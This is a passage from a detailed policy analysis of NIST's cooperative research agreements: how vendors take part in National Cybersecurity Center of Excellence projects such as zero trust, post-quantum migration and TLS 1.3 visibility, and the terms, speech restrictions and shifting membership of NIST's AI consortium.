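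The CRADA overrides Alder's usual user license. For example, if that license forbids customers to publish performance figures, the ban does not bind NIST in this project. However, NIST and the other members promise not to take apart or reverse engineer products that members have lent. Under the model agreement, NIST does not evaluate commercial products. The project can show that Alder's device works with the rest of the system, but it is not a search for hidden flaws.

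In return, Alder gets months of contact with NIST's staff and other vendors' engineers, an early view of the guidance, and a part in a design that NIST will publish for free. If hospitals then ask their suppliers for systems like it, Alder has a head start. Alder gets no money and no exclusive rights, so if its engineer and a NIST colleague invent a faster way to check laptops, Alder's competitors can use it too.

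Alder may not call the device "NIST-approved", and it needs written permission to use NIST's name in advertising. Without asking, it can use a standard statement that it is collaborating with the center on the named project and that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products in the consortium. Alder can also cite the published guide if the citation doesn't imply an endorsement. A hurried buyer may still take the connection to NIST as a recommendation.

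While at NIST, the engineer must follow the agency's rules on safety, security and conduct. But the model agreement has no clause about advice that favors the engineer's employer, so NIST's project leader has to notice if the engineer recommends a design that suits Alder's device and shuts out a competitor's.

### How many CRADAs there are

The U.S. Department of Commerce counted 2,620 active CRADAs at NIST in fiscal year 2024. NIST signed 1,212 of them that year, including 791 with small businesses. These figures overstate the amount of joint research because they include calibrations and the accreditation of private testing laboratories, which are routine services that customers pay NIST to perform.

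NIST's Technology Partnerships Office, which handles the agreements, reported 137 new CRADAs for fiscal 2023, while the Commerce Department counted 1,853. The office reported 234 for 2025. It most likely leaves out agreements for routine services, which would then have made up more than nine in ten of the department's new agreements in 2023. If so, the large share of small businesses may mostly reflect which companies need instruments calibrated.

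Even the lower numbers can't tell us how many projects NIST has, because neither set of figures comes with an explanation of whether a consortium counts as one agreement or as one per member. If NIST counts each member, the AI consortium alone could account for more agreements than the office reported for all of 2025.

Government-wide totals have similar problems. *Research and Development*, a chapter in a National Science Foundation report, says federal agencies took part in 2,936 CRADAs in fiscal 2003, down from a peak of 3,500 in 1996. The Defense and Energy Departments had three-quarters of them. By 2017, NIST counted 11,501 active CRADAs across the government, 21% more than in 2013. But the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Federal technology transfer successes continue to increase, NIST report finds* gives only 6,944 "traditional" CRADAs for 2017. Some of the apparent growth since 2003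 may come from a broader definition.

### What auditors have found

GAO's June 1993 testimony to Congress, *Technology Transfer*, compared how NIST, the Army and the Energy Department handled CRADAs. NIST and the Army had limited oversight from headquarters and few financial or administrative requirements. GAO instead criticized the Energy Department for tight central control that kept its laboratories from reaching their full potential.

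A year later, GAO reported the Energy Department's reasons for that control. The department's laboratories had a tradition of guarding secret weapons technology, and GAO and others had criticized the department for supervising its contractors poorly. Officials also hoped that a central process would draw attention to the laboratories' work with companies and help justify funding for it. In 2002 GAO was still concerned about having too few agreements, and its *Technology Transfer* examined why partnerships at the department's laboratories had declined.

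GAO was judging these agencies largely by how well they got technology to companies, and by that standard light oversight was an advantage. The U.S. Department of Commerce reports that NIST has since become faster, taking an average of 61 days to approve a CRADA in fiscal 2024, compared with 109 days in 2020. Faster approval helps small firms waiting to start work, but it doesn't show how carefully NIST checked the agreements.

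The Department of Energy (DOE) requires a final report on every CRADA, including a list of inventions. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2018) found that the laboratories it reviewed had not collected and passed on all of these reports. It had raised the problem before, and managers had considered it fixed. Without a final report, people outside a project can't easily tell what the partners produced.

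Only one of these four audits, the 1993 testimony, covers NIST. The auditors were looking at speed, paperwork and the number of partnerships, not at whether a company had influenced a laboratory's findings. Their silence about such influence is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

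## How vendors take part in the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence

Vendors lend products and engineers to the NCCoE under consortium CRADAs, and NIST then publishes guides that name the products. In January 2026 the NCCoE counted 22 active projects, more than 180 formal collaborators and over 700 products demonstrated. The center's stated mission is to "accelerate the adoption of secure technologies", so a project that helps a company sell something is not improper. It would be more worrying if vendors also decided which problems the center works on and which kinds of product its guides call for.

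### From a problem to a practice guide

Some NCCoE projects involve no lent products. For example, the center works informally with an industry to write a profile, which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to that industry's risks. Vendors matter most in what the center calls technology demonstrations. One of these is about how a factory can recover from a cyberattack, and it shows most of the steps:

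1. **Choosing the problem.** According to the NCCoE, staff look for a nationwide challenge that fits NIST's expertise and resources, that commercial technology can address, and that industry participants consistently name as a priority.
2. **Draft description.** Staff publish a plan and invite comments. The NCCoE draft for a project on encrypted traffic included a proposed design and a list of the components it needed. For a possible project on identifying AI agents, the center started even earlier, with a concept paper that was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026.
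3. **Public notice.** NIST invites companies to take part through the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The factory notice, NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyberattack* (2022), lists 13 types of component, from firewalls to a "data historian", which records what the machines have been doing. All products must already be on sale.
4. **Letters of interest.** A company writes to NIST to say which components it can offer. It also commits to giving the other participants access to its experts and to the interfaces of its product.
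5. **Selection.** Within each category, NIST accepts complete letters in order of arrival until it has as many participants as it needs.
6. **Agreement.** Each selected company signs the consortium CRADA.
7. **Laboratory build.** The vendors help NIST connect their products into a working system.
8. **Practice guide.** NIST publishes a draft for comment and then a final guide in its Special Publication 1800 series. These guides include parts lists and configuration files, so that readers can rebuild the system.

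All this can take years. NIST published the factory notice in December 2022, and NCCoE's *Project Portfolio Webinar* (2026) shows that the center was still preparing the draft guide in February 2026.

Demonstrations have to use commercial technology, so the process favors problems that existing products address. If a factory's best protection were to disconnect its old machines from the internet, no vendor would have anything to lend. The center could still give that advice in a profile or a white paper, but it would be an odd subject for a laboratory build.

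### Collaborators and partners

A company can join a single project or become a partner of the whole center, and many do both. NCCoE's *Collaborate with Us* describes the two roles:

| | Project collaborator | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | CRADA for one project | Memorandum of understanding with the center |
| How to apply | Letter of interest, after a public notice | Interest form, at any time |
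| Basis for selection | Fit with the project's scope and technical requirements, in order of arrival | Fit with the center's mission and projects |
| Contribution | Hardware, software or expertise for that project | A pledge of the same for the center's projects, and guest researchers if the company wishes |
| Role in choosing projects | Can comment, as anyone can | Helps the center identify new projects |

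The center encourages companies to support individual projects before they apply to its partner program, the National Cybersecurity Excellence Partnership. In its 2026 webinar, the center listed "direction" first among the things partners provide, ahead of resources and expertise.

The program began with 11 companies, including Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Symantec, which held a signing ceremony with NIST in April 2013. In *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) Partnership-Signing Ceremony*, Patrick Gallagher, then NIST's director, told them that "we wouldn't be here today if it wasn't for you". A few minutes later he said much the same about Senator Barbara Mikulski, who had secured the center's funding, so the line is weaker evidence of dependence on the companies than a critic could make it seem.

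NCCoE's *Partners*, a page from December 2020, lists 29 member organizations, which had a standing role in finding new projects. Most sell security products or other information technology, and none is a bank, hospital or consumer group. Customers can still suggest projects at the center's events or through its communities of interest, which are open to individuals.

### MITRE's part

Staff at a federally funded research and development center, not NIST employees or vendors, do much of the NCCoE's engineering. Such a center is a research organization that a private body runs for the government under a long-term contract. NIST announced in 2013 that it would sponsor one to support the NCCoE. University System of Maryland's *USM, MITRE Partner to Operate New Cybersecurity R&D Center* (2014) reports that NIST chose the nonprofit MITRE Corporation to run it, with the university system as its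 partner.

MITRE gives the NCCoE skilled people who do not work for a vendor. Federal procurement rules also require research centers like the one MITRE runs to avoid organizational conflicts of interest. When two vendors disagree about a design, a MITRE engineer with no product to defend can check their arguments in the laboratory.

On the other hand, NIST has few of its own people on some projects. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, February 2025 draft), the guide on encrypted traffic, has 18 authors, of whom five work for MITRE and one for NIST. If NIST cut its contract with MITRE, the center would probably depend much more on vendors.

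### Who gets a place

Selecting vendors in order of arrival makes favoritism harder. An official cannot easily hold a place for a preferred company, and a large vendor has no formal advantage over a small one. NIST staff still have some discretion because they decide whether a product meets the technical requirements and how many participants each category needs.

The rule does less to prevent capture, because it applies regardless of whether the participants all want the same thing. Ten vendors could join in a fair order and still all prefer a design that requires customers to buy more software.

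Partners may also have an advantage over other vendors. The notice that created the program, NIST's *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE)* (2012), gave them priority in projects, but only for equipment they already had at the center and for components that worked with it. NIST's *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) 5G Cybersecurity* (2020), a notice for a mobile network project, ruled out priority for partners. The factory notice and the 2021 notice on encrypted traffic do not mention partners.

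Even without priority, a partner benefits from knowing about a project early. If it helped to identify the project, it can ask its managers for an engineer and a product months before the public notice appears. A rival that first reads about the project in the Federal Register can only start asking then, when places may already be filling up.

NIST's staff write the product categories, which come from the project description. Vendors can influence them by commenting on the draft, and sometimes more directly. In the factory notice, NIST said it planned to identify components "in collaboration with members of the business community and vendors of cybersecurity solutions". The wording of a category can matter more than who fills it. Once the list includes a "behavior anomaly detection tool", the finished design will most likely contain one, and a manufacturer who follows the guide may well buy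 one. All sellers of such tools benefit, including those that never joined the project.

The main cost of taking part is an engineer's time, since the paperwork is light. NIST's *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) Participant Letter(s) of Interest (LoI)* (2025) estimates 120 respondents and two hours for each letter. If an engineer costs a company $200,000 a year and spends a quarter of their time on a project for four years, the company spends $200,000, not counting the product and its support. A large vendor can treat that as part of its marketing budget, but it is a serious sum for a firm with ten employees. An open-source project with no company behind it may have no engineer to send.

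Small firms might still find taking part worthwhile if their entire business is in the project's subject. An organization with no product can also join by offering expertise, as several banks have done. Hospitals, schools and privacy groups could in principle do the same, but they would be paying staff to work on a guide that brings them no sales.

### Zero trust: 24 vendors and 19 systems

A zero trust system checks every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems that the NCCoE built with 24 vendors. The work took four years, according to Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust*. NIST published five drafts between August 2022 and December 2024 and the final guide in June 2025.

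Only nine of the 24 vendors were on the December 2020 partner list, or eleven counting Broadcom and Omnissa, which took over products from VMware, a listed partner.

The policy engine, the software that decides whether to grant each request, is probably the most valuable part of a zero trust system to supply. According to the guide's product lists, 15 of the 24 vendors supplied a policy engine for at least one system. Microsoft supplied one for four systems, and no other vendor did so for more than two. Products from DigiCert, Mandiant and Tenable appear in all 19 systems. Trellix is one of the 24 vendors, but none of the lists includes a Trellix product.

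Where vendors offered similar products, Borchert and colleagues say they "made an effort to showcase capabilities from each vendor when possible". In other cases they asked the vendors to work out a solution among themselves. For each system, they also chose products that already worked together without extra programming.

A single recommended design would have greatly benefited the companies in it, and including 19 designs makes it much harder for one vendor to capture the guide. It also shows readers that there are several ways to do the job. But the goal of showcasing every vendor is diplomatic rather than technical, and a buyer might have learned more from a guide that explained which four or five designs were simplest. Choosing products that already work together also favors established companies, which have had more time to make deals with one another.

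The guide advises readers to start with the systems whose products are closest to what they already have. That could save customers from replacing equipment unnecessarily. It also helps the vendors with the most existing customers.

Of the 95 listed authors, 78 are vendor employees, 10 are from MITRE, 5 are from NIST and 2 are consultants. All 24 vendors have at least one author, and IBM has eight. These numbers don't prove that the vendors controlled the text. Much of the full guide consists of instructions for setting up particular products, which a vendor's engineers are the obvious people to write. Influence would matter in the general advice on how to plan a zero trust system, but the author list does not show who wrote which part.

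### Post-quantum migration: a growing consortium

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break some of the encryption that most organizations now use. In August 2024 NIST issued three standards for encryption and digital signatures that should resist such a machine, and the NCCoE has a project to help organizations switch to them. bdpatoday's *NCCoE Announces Technology Collaborators for the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography Project* (2022) names the first 12 collaborators, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft. By February 2026 the NCCoE listed 58, among them five banks, the National Security Agency and the US Army.

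Most members joined after the first group, as NIST's notices generally allow, so joining early was not essential in this case. The mix of members has also changed and now includes banks and government agencies, which mostly buy this technology instead of selling it. They have reason to object if a vendor exaggerates how hard the migration will be.

One part of the project demonstrates tools that search an organization's systems for old encryption, and the other checks whether different vendors' versions of the new encryption work together. NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* says that for these checks "the collaborators agreed on a common scope" that let them test with widely used standards. So the companies openly helped set the agenda. This was fairly harmless, because the point of such testing is to find incompatible products before customers do, and that requires vendors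 to agree on what to connect.

The project's first subject, the search tools, is more commercially sensitive. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget director, sped up the switch across the federal government. Agencies must find their old encryption before they can replace it, so sellers of search tools can expect more federal customers. That demand comes from a White House order and would exist without the NCCoE project.

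The center has not yet finished a practice guide on the migration. It published preliminary drafts, then decided to issue updates as shorter papers. Two of these, on the search tools, were in preparation in February 2026. Vendors have spent more than three years on the project without the finished guide that a project usually ends with.

### TLS 1.3: reading encrypted traffic

The NCCoE's project on Transport Layer Security (TLS) was much more controversial. TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Under the older version, TLS 1.2, a bank could give its monitoring equipment a copy of the long-lived key on its web server. The equipment could then record traffic inside the bank's data center and decrypt it to look for fraud or malware, or to find out why a payment had failed.

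TLS 1.3 ends this practice by using a new key for each session. Someone who steals the server's long-lived key can no longer use it to decrypt recordings of past traffic, a property called forward secrecy. The bank's monitoring equipment can no longer use that key to decrypt traffic either.

*Impact of TLS 1.3 on Enterprise Network Operations* (Fenter, Green and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project began with a May 2017 roundtable of NIST, its NCCoE partners and representatives of finance, manufacturing, health care and government. The participants concluded that all four sectors needed to inspect their own traffic. Under the resulting plan, a central system would give both the servers and the monitoring equipment a key, which the servers would reuse for a limited time. One stated objective was to encourage vendors to support this approach in commercial products.

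In July 2017 the group presented the plan to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that develops TLS. *TLS 1.3 Wiretapping*, a blog post from that month, reports a "ferocious outburst of controversy" in which one side alleged an attempt to fundamentally weaken web security and the other defended the plan as a practical way to manage traffic in data centers.

The two sides disagreed about several things:

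- **Whether it was wiretapping.** Fenter and colleagues argued that it was not, because the server knowingly accepts the shared key. The person at the other end of the connection, however, may have no idea that the server has done so.
- **How much security it cost.** Fenter and colleagues accepted that reusing keys reduces forward secrecy, and proposed changing the keys regularly. A thief who got hold of one could still read everything sent during its lifetime.
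- **Whether there were better ways.** A company can log data at the server itself, or decrypt traffic at a proxy, a computer in the middle of the connection. Fenter and colleagues objected to the cost and delay of proxies, and doubted that most servers could record traffic on the necessary scale.
- **Whether it would stay in the data center.** The plan was for use inside an organization's own network. Once vendors sell equipment that can read TLS 1.3 traffic, though, somebody may install it elsewhere.

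Russ Housley, one of the presenters, tried another approach the following year. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) proposed an extension to the protocol. The IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without the extension.

The NCCoE went ahead, but under tighter conditions. NIST's *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) Addressing Visibility Challenges With TLS 1.3* (2021) ruled out products that changed TLS 1.3 or kept customers on an older version. Products could give up forward secrecy inside an organization only if they preserved it for internet traffic. Vendors whose products shared keys also had to show they could store those keys safely and delete them on time. These conditions address some of the 2017 objections, although the notice does not mention the dispute.

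NIST published its first draft in May 2023, took comments until late June, and issued a second draft the following January. In *NIST*, a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list, Mattsson (2024) complained that NIST still had not published the comments eight months after the first draft. Mattsson, who works for the telecommunications company Ericsson, asked whether the project was "merely a marketing ploy for the collaborating vendors". He exempted NIST's cryptographers from this criticism and praised their openness. He also reported that two telecommunications bodies had agreed that companies should keep using fresh keys and do any monitoring at the ends of the connection.

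His question about marketing is not evidence that vendors controlled the project. His complaint about the comments is stronger, because outsiders could not tell how NIST had weighed the objections without seeing them. Anyone could request the comments under the Freedom of Information Act, but that is slow and puts the work on the critics.

By the February 2025 draft, vendors had a large part in the writing. At least seven of its 18 authors worked for companies that sell network, security or certificate-management products. Housley is one of the authors. Souppaya and colleagues thank people from JPMorgan, Blue Cross Blue Shield and U.S. Bank, including U.S. Bank's Steven Fenter, who had helped present the 2017 plan. The draft's keywords include "bounded lifetime" and "passive decryption", so the options probably still included keys that servers keep for a limited period.

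NIST's *Now Available* announced the final guide in September 2025, more than eight years after the roundtable. The guide's techniques apply only to traffic inside an organization, according to NCCoE's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*.

This is good evidence of agenda-setting, because the center's partners were at the meeting where the project started and the NCCoE pursued the subject despite fierce opposition from protocol experts. It is much weaker evidence of capture. Banks and hospitals had their own reasons for wanting to read their traffic, so sellers of monitoring equipment may not have been the main force behind the project. NIST also narrowed the plan in ways that limited what vendors could offer.

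The public interest was also unclear. A bank that cannot inspect its traffic may miss an intruder, or put off adopting TLS 1.3, which would leave its customers with weaker encryption. Critics could reply that guidance from NIST makes key sharing respectable and gives companies less reason to build safer forms of monitoring. Both arguments depend on what companies would have done without the guide, and nobody in the dispute had a good way to find out.

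### Does a named product look like an endorsed one?

Every practice guide carries a disclaimer. Borchert and colleagues warn that naming a product does not imply "recommendation or endorsement by NIST or NCCoE", or mean that the product is the best available. The CRADA reinforces the disclaimer by limiting how vendors can advertise their involvement.

Publicity about the projects tends to be less careful. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline *NIST Selects Post-Quantum for National Cybersecurity Center Project* refers to a company named Post-Quantum. NIST did select it, but a reader could easily think NIST had judged its product better than its competitors'. A summary in SecurityInfoWatch's *QuSecure Joins NIST NCCoE Consortium to Accelerate Post-Quantum Migration Efforts* (2026) describes the company as joining the center to "evaluate and validate" solutions, though the NCCoE's standard position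 is that it does not validate products. AppViewX, a vendor in the TLS project, issued a press release the day a draft came out to announce that it had contributed.

These examples show how vendors and the trade press present participation, not what buyers believe. A large bank's security team is probably harder to mislead than a small company with no security specialist.

A vendor can gain even if every buyer understands the disclaimer, because the guide contains tested instructions for connecting the named products to one another. A customer that chooses a competitor's product has to work out the connections itself. This makes the named product cheaper to install, whether or not it is better.

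There is little evidence about how large these effects are. The NCCoE reports that several federal agencies have adopted solutions based on its zero trust demonstrations, but does not name the agencies or count the installations. NCCoE's *Partner, Collaborator, and Industry Quotations* quotes a security official at M&T Bank who found two draft guides helpful. Most of the other people quoted work for vendors, and the center chose which quotations to publish. None of this shows how many organizations have followed a guide, or whether the named vendors sold more as a result.

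When a category fills up, some vendors miss out only because their letters arrived a little late. A researcher with NIST's records might be able to find out whether taking part affects sales by comparing these vendors' later sales with those of the vendors that narrowly got in.

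## Membership terms of the AI consortium

Members of the AI consortium contribute expertise, data or models to working groups, whereas companies in an NCCoE project lend products to a laboratory. NIST published a template for the consortium agreement in December 2023, a month before the work began, and in 2026 sent members an amendment to sign. Every member gets the same terms, as in any consortium CRADA. Those terms make it hard for a company to buy influence or prevent the publication of an embarrassing result. Since 2026 they have also limited what members can say publicly about the consortium, which affects critics as well as companies seeking publicity.

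### What members pay and who decides

Clause 3.5 of the template requires each member to pay $1,000 a year and make an intellectual contribution. Fees from 290 members would total $290,000 a year, about 0.5% of the $56 million that NIST's laboratories had for AI in 2026. Losing one member's fee would barely affect NIST's budget, so the fee gives no member leverage over the agency.

As at the NCCoE, staff time is the main cost. One day a week from an engineer who costs $200,000 a year comes to $40,000. Microsoft could easily afford several people at that price, but Queer in AI, a volunteer organization that is also a member, might struggle to provide one. The requirement also keeps out anyone who only wants to observe, such as a consumer group that wants to sit in on meetings to learn what the companies are asking for.

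NIST may have dropped the fee since then. Its application page doesn't mention one, and PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the notice that relaunched the consortium, describes joining as free.

Under clause 3.6, members collaborate in working groups, which NIST now calls task groups. Clause 3.7 provides for steering committees. NIST picks their members, and its consortium manager has the final say. In NIST's 2026 agreement for a consortium on food testing, every member has a seat on the steering committee, but the NIST manager can overrule that committee too.

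Companies therefore can't take control of either consortium by outvoting NIST. But a manager needs a good reason to overrule a committee, and the committee will often know more about AI models than the manager does. If everyone on it says that a proposed test would cost too much to run, a short-staffed NIST may be unable to check. Academics or competitors on the committee could challenge the estimate, so it matters whom NIST picks. The public member list doesn't show who sits on the committees.

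### Publishing results

Clause 4.5 puts an embargo on members' results until the combined results of all members first become public. The food agreement has the same embargo. NIST first gives members at least 30 days to review the planned publication, but only for proprietary information.

Suppose a university and an AI developer try out a draft test of how often chatbots invent legal citations, and the developer's chatbot does badly. The developer can ask NIST to take a trade secret out of the report, but it has no right to have the score removed for being embarrassing or to have the conclusion softened. The score would probably not count as proprietary, since the food agreement uses that word only for information developed entirely at private expense.

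The CRADA statute lets NIST keep some joint results confidential for five years. Another clause in the food agreement requires NIST to do so for confidential data about something a member has contributed, unless the member agrees to disclosure. In an AI project, a similar clause could give a developer more control over measurements of an unreleased model than the 30-day review does.

The embargo is harder on the university, which cannot disclose the score until NIST publishes. The food agreement sets no deadline for publication, so if NIST postponed the report or dropped the test, a member could wait indefinitely. However, that embargo covers only results from the joint research, so a university could run a similar test on its own and publish at once.

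There is a reasonable case for an embargo. Without one, a company could announce its good results early and say nothing about the bad ones until NIST's report came out months later.

Clause 4.6 keeps tests of specific models out of the consortium if they raise national security concerns. Members can discuss how to measure whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, but they can't use the consortium to run that test on a particular company's chatbot. The clause keeps dangerous details away from hundreds of organizations. As a result, some of the findings that could hurt a developer most have to come from elsewhere, chiefly the AI center, which tests models under separate agreements with the developers.

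According to PolicyRisk, a 2026 change lets NIST set up separate groups for national security work, choose their members at its sole discretion and impose extra security requirements. Restricted access is normal for such work, but a few companies could dominate a small closed group more easily than a large open one, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

### Inventions, amendments and departures

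Clause 5.1 puts inventions from the joint work in the public domain, as the NCCoE's model agreement does. A company might still gain from inventions it already owns. For example, it could propose a test that runs best on its own software, which would give everyone who adopted the free method a reason to buy that software. The food agreement does not affect members' existing intellectual property, and few companies would join an AI consortium whose agreement did.

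As at the NCCoE, members must sign NIST's amendments or risk termination (clause 6.1). NIST used this power in 2026 to give the consortium a "refocused direction". NIST (2026) wrote in the official notice that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments, but told them in an announcement the same day that they must. An organization that had joined mainly to work on safety had to accept the new direction or risk losing its place.

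Identical amendments stop a single large company from bargaining for better terms, but they also make it easier to direct NIST politically, because whoever controls NIST can rewrite hundreds of agreements at once.

Clause 6.2 lets either NIST or a member end the membership on 30 days' notice, and the food agreement requires no reason. As at the NCCoE, this gives the most leverage to the members that contribute most. A small advocacy group has little to threaten NIST with, and has to consider that NIST could end its membership just as quickly.

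### Joining since 2026

NIST began accepting letters of interest in November 2023 and had more than 600 by 15 January 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). It later closed the consortium to new applicants. In December 2024 it expected to reopen applications in 2025, but it did not issue the formal invitation until May 2026.

Organizations can now apply at any time, and NIST expects to review applications about twice a year. It estimates that the form takes five minutes to complete. Foreign organizations can apply, but individuals can't.

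NIST selects members in order of arrival, as already set out in the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). The order matters less here than at the NCCoE, which has a limited number of places for each type of component, because NIST has not announced a maximum size for the AI consortium. Its screening of applicants probably matters more. NIST's July 2026 FAQs state that the agency vets every applicant under its "internal processes and procedures", but they don't give the grounds for rejection. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether NIST rejected an organization for security reasons or because it expected the organization to be a nuisance.

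Each member must also name in its agreement everyone who contributes, including people who help informally or who assist with the research without ever dealing with NIST or another member. To add someone, the member needs an amendment, and the new person can't start until NIST has returned the signed copy. In July 2026 NIST was postponing these changes until it had finished the amendments on the new terms. The food consortium uses a short form instead, which NIST must still countersign.

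With these names, NIST can notice if a company's lobbyist joins a technical group. Outsiders cannot check this from the public member list, which shows only organizations. The rule is also awkward for a university whose graduate students come and go.

### What members can say in public

Companies have a motive to exaggerate their connection with NIST, as some of the publicity around NCCoE projects shows. The 2026 amendment leaves them little room to do so. According to the FAQs, a member may say that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science, and must add a disclaimer much like the NCCoE's. NIST says that "any further public statements should not be made" and warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members that go beyond the approved text. A company must use that text even in a LinkedIn post saying it is excited to be a member.

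Members can share posts and articles about the consortium only if NIST was the original source. Taken literally, this stops a member from reposting a newspaper story about the consortium. NIST also asks members to submit drafts of planned opinion pieces for review and clearance by the consortium's staff and NIST's public affairs office.

NIST could prevent false claims of endorsement with a much narrower restriction. Like the NCCoE's agreement, the food agreement gives members a statement they may use without asking and bans unapproved advertising. Apart from the embargo on results, it does not stop a member from telling a journalist that the food consortium is badly run.

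The AI consortium's rules probably prevent false claims of endorsement, but they can also silence critics. If a civil rights group saw a task group drop a test for discrimination after several companies objected, it couldn't describe this in the approved statement. If it wrote an opinion piece, it would have to show the draft to NIST, even if the piece criticized NIST. Members may review NIST's publications only for proprietary information, but the FAQs put no such limit on NIST's review of what members write, and set no deadline for it.

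The FAQs also do not make clear which subjects need clearance. NIST most likely means pieces about the consortium, but a cautious member might also hold back an article about federal AI policy in general.

The same rules apply to a developer that wants to say in a newspaper that the consortium's work makes a new law unnecessary. This is a benefit, because companies do cite voluntary work to argue against legislation. But the rules cover only public statements, so the developer can still make the argument to officials in private. A small advocacy group loses more, because publicity may be the only pressure it can apply.

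A member could leave to speak freely, but it would lose access to the work, and the FAQs do not state whether the limits end with membership. The food agreement preserves employees' existing legal rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but those rights would be of little use to someone who merely thought a task group had chosen a bad test. NIST has not published a list of the pieces it has reviewed or refused to clear, so outsiders cannot tell how often the rules have kept a critic quiet.

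The restrictions matter more because outsiders have few other ways to learn what the consortium does. In the founding notice, NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent". NIST's current application page has nearly the same sentence but omits "open and transparent". The page offers members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes a December 2024 gathering at which members presented a template for reporting risks and research on chemical and biological misuse. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported in May 2026 that NIST had not released records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. However, NIST's account doesn't describe any disagreement, and under the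 2026 terms members need NIST's permission to discuss their disagreements in public.

### How many members there are

NIST's list from the launch in February 2024 has 225 entries for 222 organizations, because Humane Intelligence appears twice and the universities of Oklahoma and Buffalo each have two institutes listed.

The consortium had more than 290 members by December 2024, and NIST's slides from March 2026 still gave that figure. The May 2026 notice gives "more than 280" as the number the consortium had brought together, which may not be the number that still had active agreements.

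NIST's membership list of 20 October 2026 has only 190 entries. Duquesne University and the state universities at Albany and Buffalo each appear twice, which leaves 187 organizations. One entry reads "Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (KPMG LLP)", so it is unclear whether the accounting firm KPMG is still a member.

Of the 222 organizations on the first list, 132 were also on the October 2026 list and 89 were not, with KPMG in doubt. Another 55 were new since February 2024. If membership fell from more than 290 to 190, the consortium lost at least 100 members. Only about 90 of them were on the first list, so some organizations must have joined after the launch and left before October 2026, and these appear on neither list.

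NIST has not explained the fall. An organization may be missing from a list because it withdrew, merged with another member or had not yet signed the amendment, among other reasons. The lists alone are not evidence that anyone left in protest or that NIST pushed anyone out.

### Companies, universities and civil society

At the launch, NIST described the consortium as a mix of AI creators and users, academics, researchers from government and industry, and civil society. The table below sorts the members of both lists by these rules:

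- AI developers are companies that train their own general-purpose language models. In October 2026 they were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Salesforce and xAI, which is on the list as SpaceXAI.
- Other companies are all remaining businesses, from banks and weapons manufacturers to startups that test AI. Hospitals and health insurers count here even if they are nonprofits.
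- Trade associations are bodies whose members are mainly companies.
- Consultancies and law firms mainly sell advice, audits or legal services.
- Universities include their institutes and research foundations.
- Civil society covers the other nonprofits: advocacy groups, think tanks, AI safety groups, professional societies and research organizations such as RAND.
- Government means federal and state agencies.

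| | February 2024 | Gone by October 2026 | New by October 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 16 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Other companies | 85 | 42 | 31 | 74 |
| Trade associations | 13 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Consultancies and law firms | 18 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Universities | 36 | 8 | 13 | 41 |
| Civil society | 51 | 25 | 6 | 32 |
| Government | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 222 | 90 | 55 | 187 |

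The table treats the combined Kaiser and KPMG entry as Kaiser, so it counts KPMG as gone. Some other members could go in a different row. For example, Adobe and ElevenLabs, which are known for image and voice models rather than language models, are in the row for other companies. Moving a few such members would not change the main results.

Businesses and their associations and advisers made up about 60% of the members on both dates, so by this measure the consortium has not become more commercial. Universities' share of the membership grew from 16% to 22%, while civil society's share fell from 23% to 17%.

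About half of the civil society groups had gone by October 2026, as had about half of the "other companies". But 31 new companies joined, compared with only six new civil society groups. The cost of taking part may be one reason for the difference, but the lists can't show that.

These figures count organizations, some of which are closely connected. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Beckman Coulter belongs to Danaher, which is also a member. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers, most of which also have their own memberships. A developer can therefore make the same point in a task group through its own staff and through one or more associations.

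### Who is no longer on the list

The four AI developers no longer listed are Databricks, Hugging Face, Imbue and Stability AI. The best-known developers from 2024, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, are all still members. Other companies missing from the October 2026 list include the chipmaker AMD, Bank of America, Pfizer, Visa, Wells Fargo, Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton. Stanford, Princeton and New York University are also missing.

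Several of the missing nonprofits represent people affected by AI systems rather than those who build or buy them. They include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the civil rights group UnidosUS and the education fund of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the largest American federation of labor unions, is also missing. Although only a provisional member, it was the sole union body on the 2024 list, and the current list has none.

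Of the three public agencies that were members in 2024, only Kansas remains. California's technology department and the federal agency that runs Medicare are no longer members, while the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has joined. That leaves few members with experience running public services that use AI.

The consortium still has members that are likely to disagree with the companies. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the Center for Democracy and Technology remain, and the World Privacy Forum and Black in AI have joined. Most of the AI safety groups stayed, including Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, is a new member.

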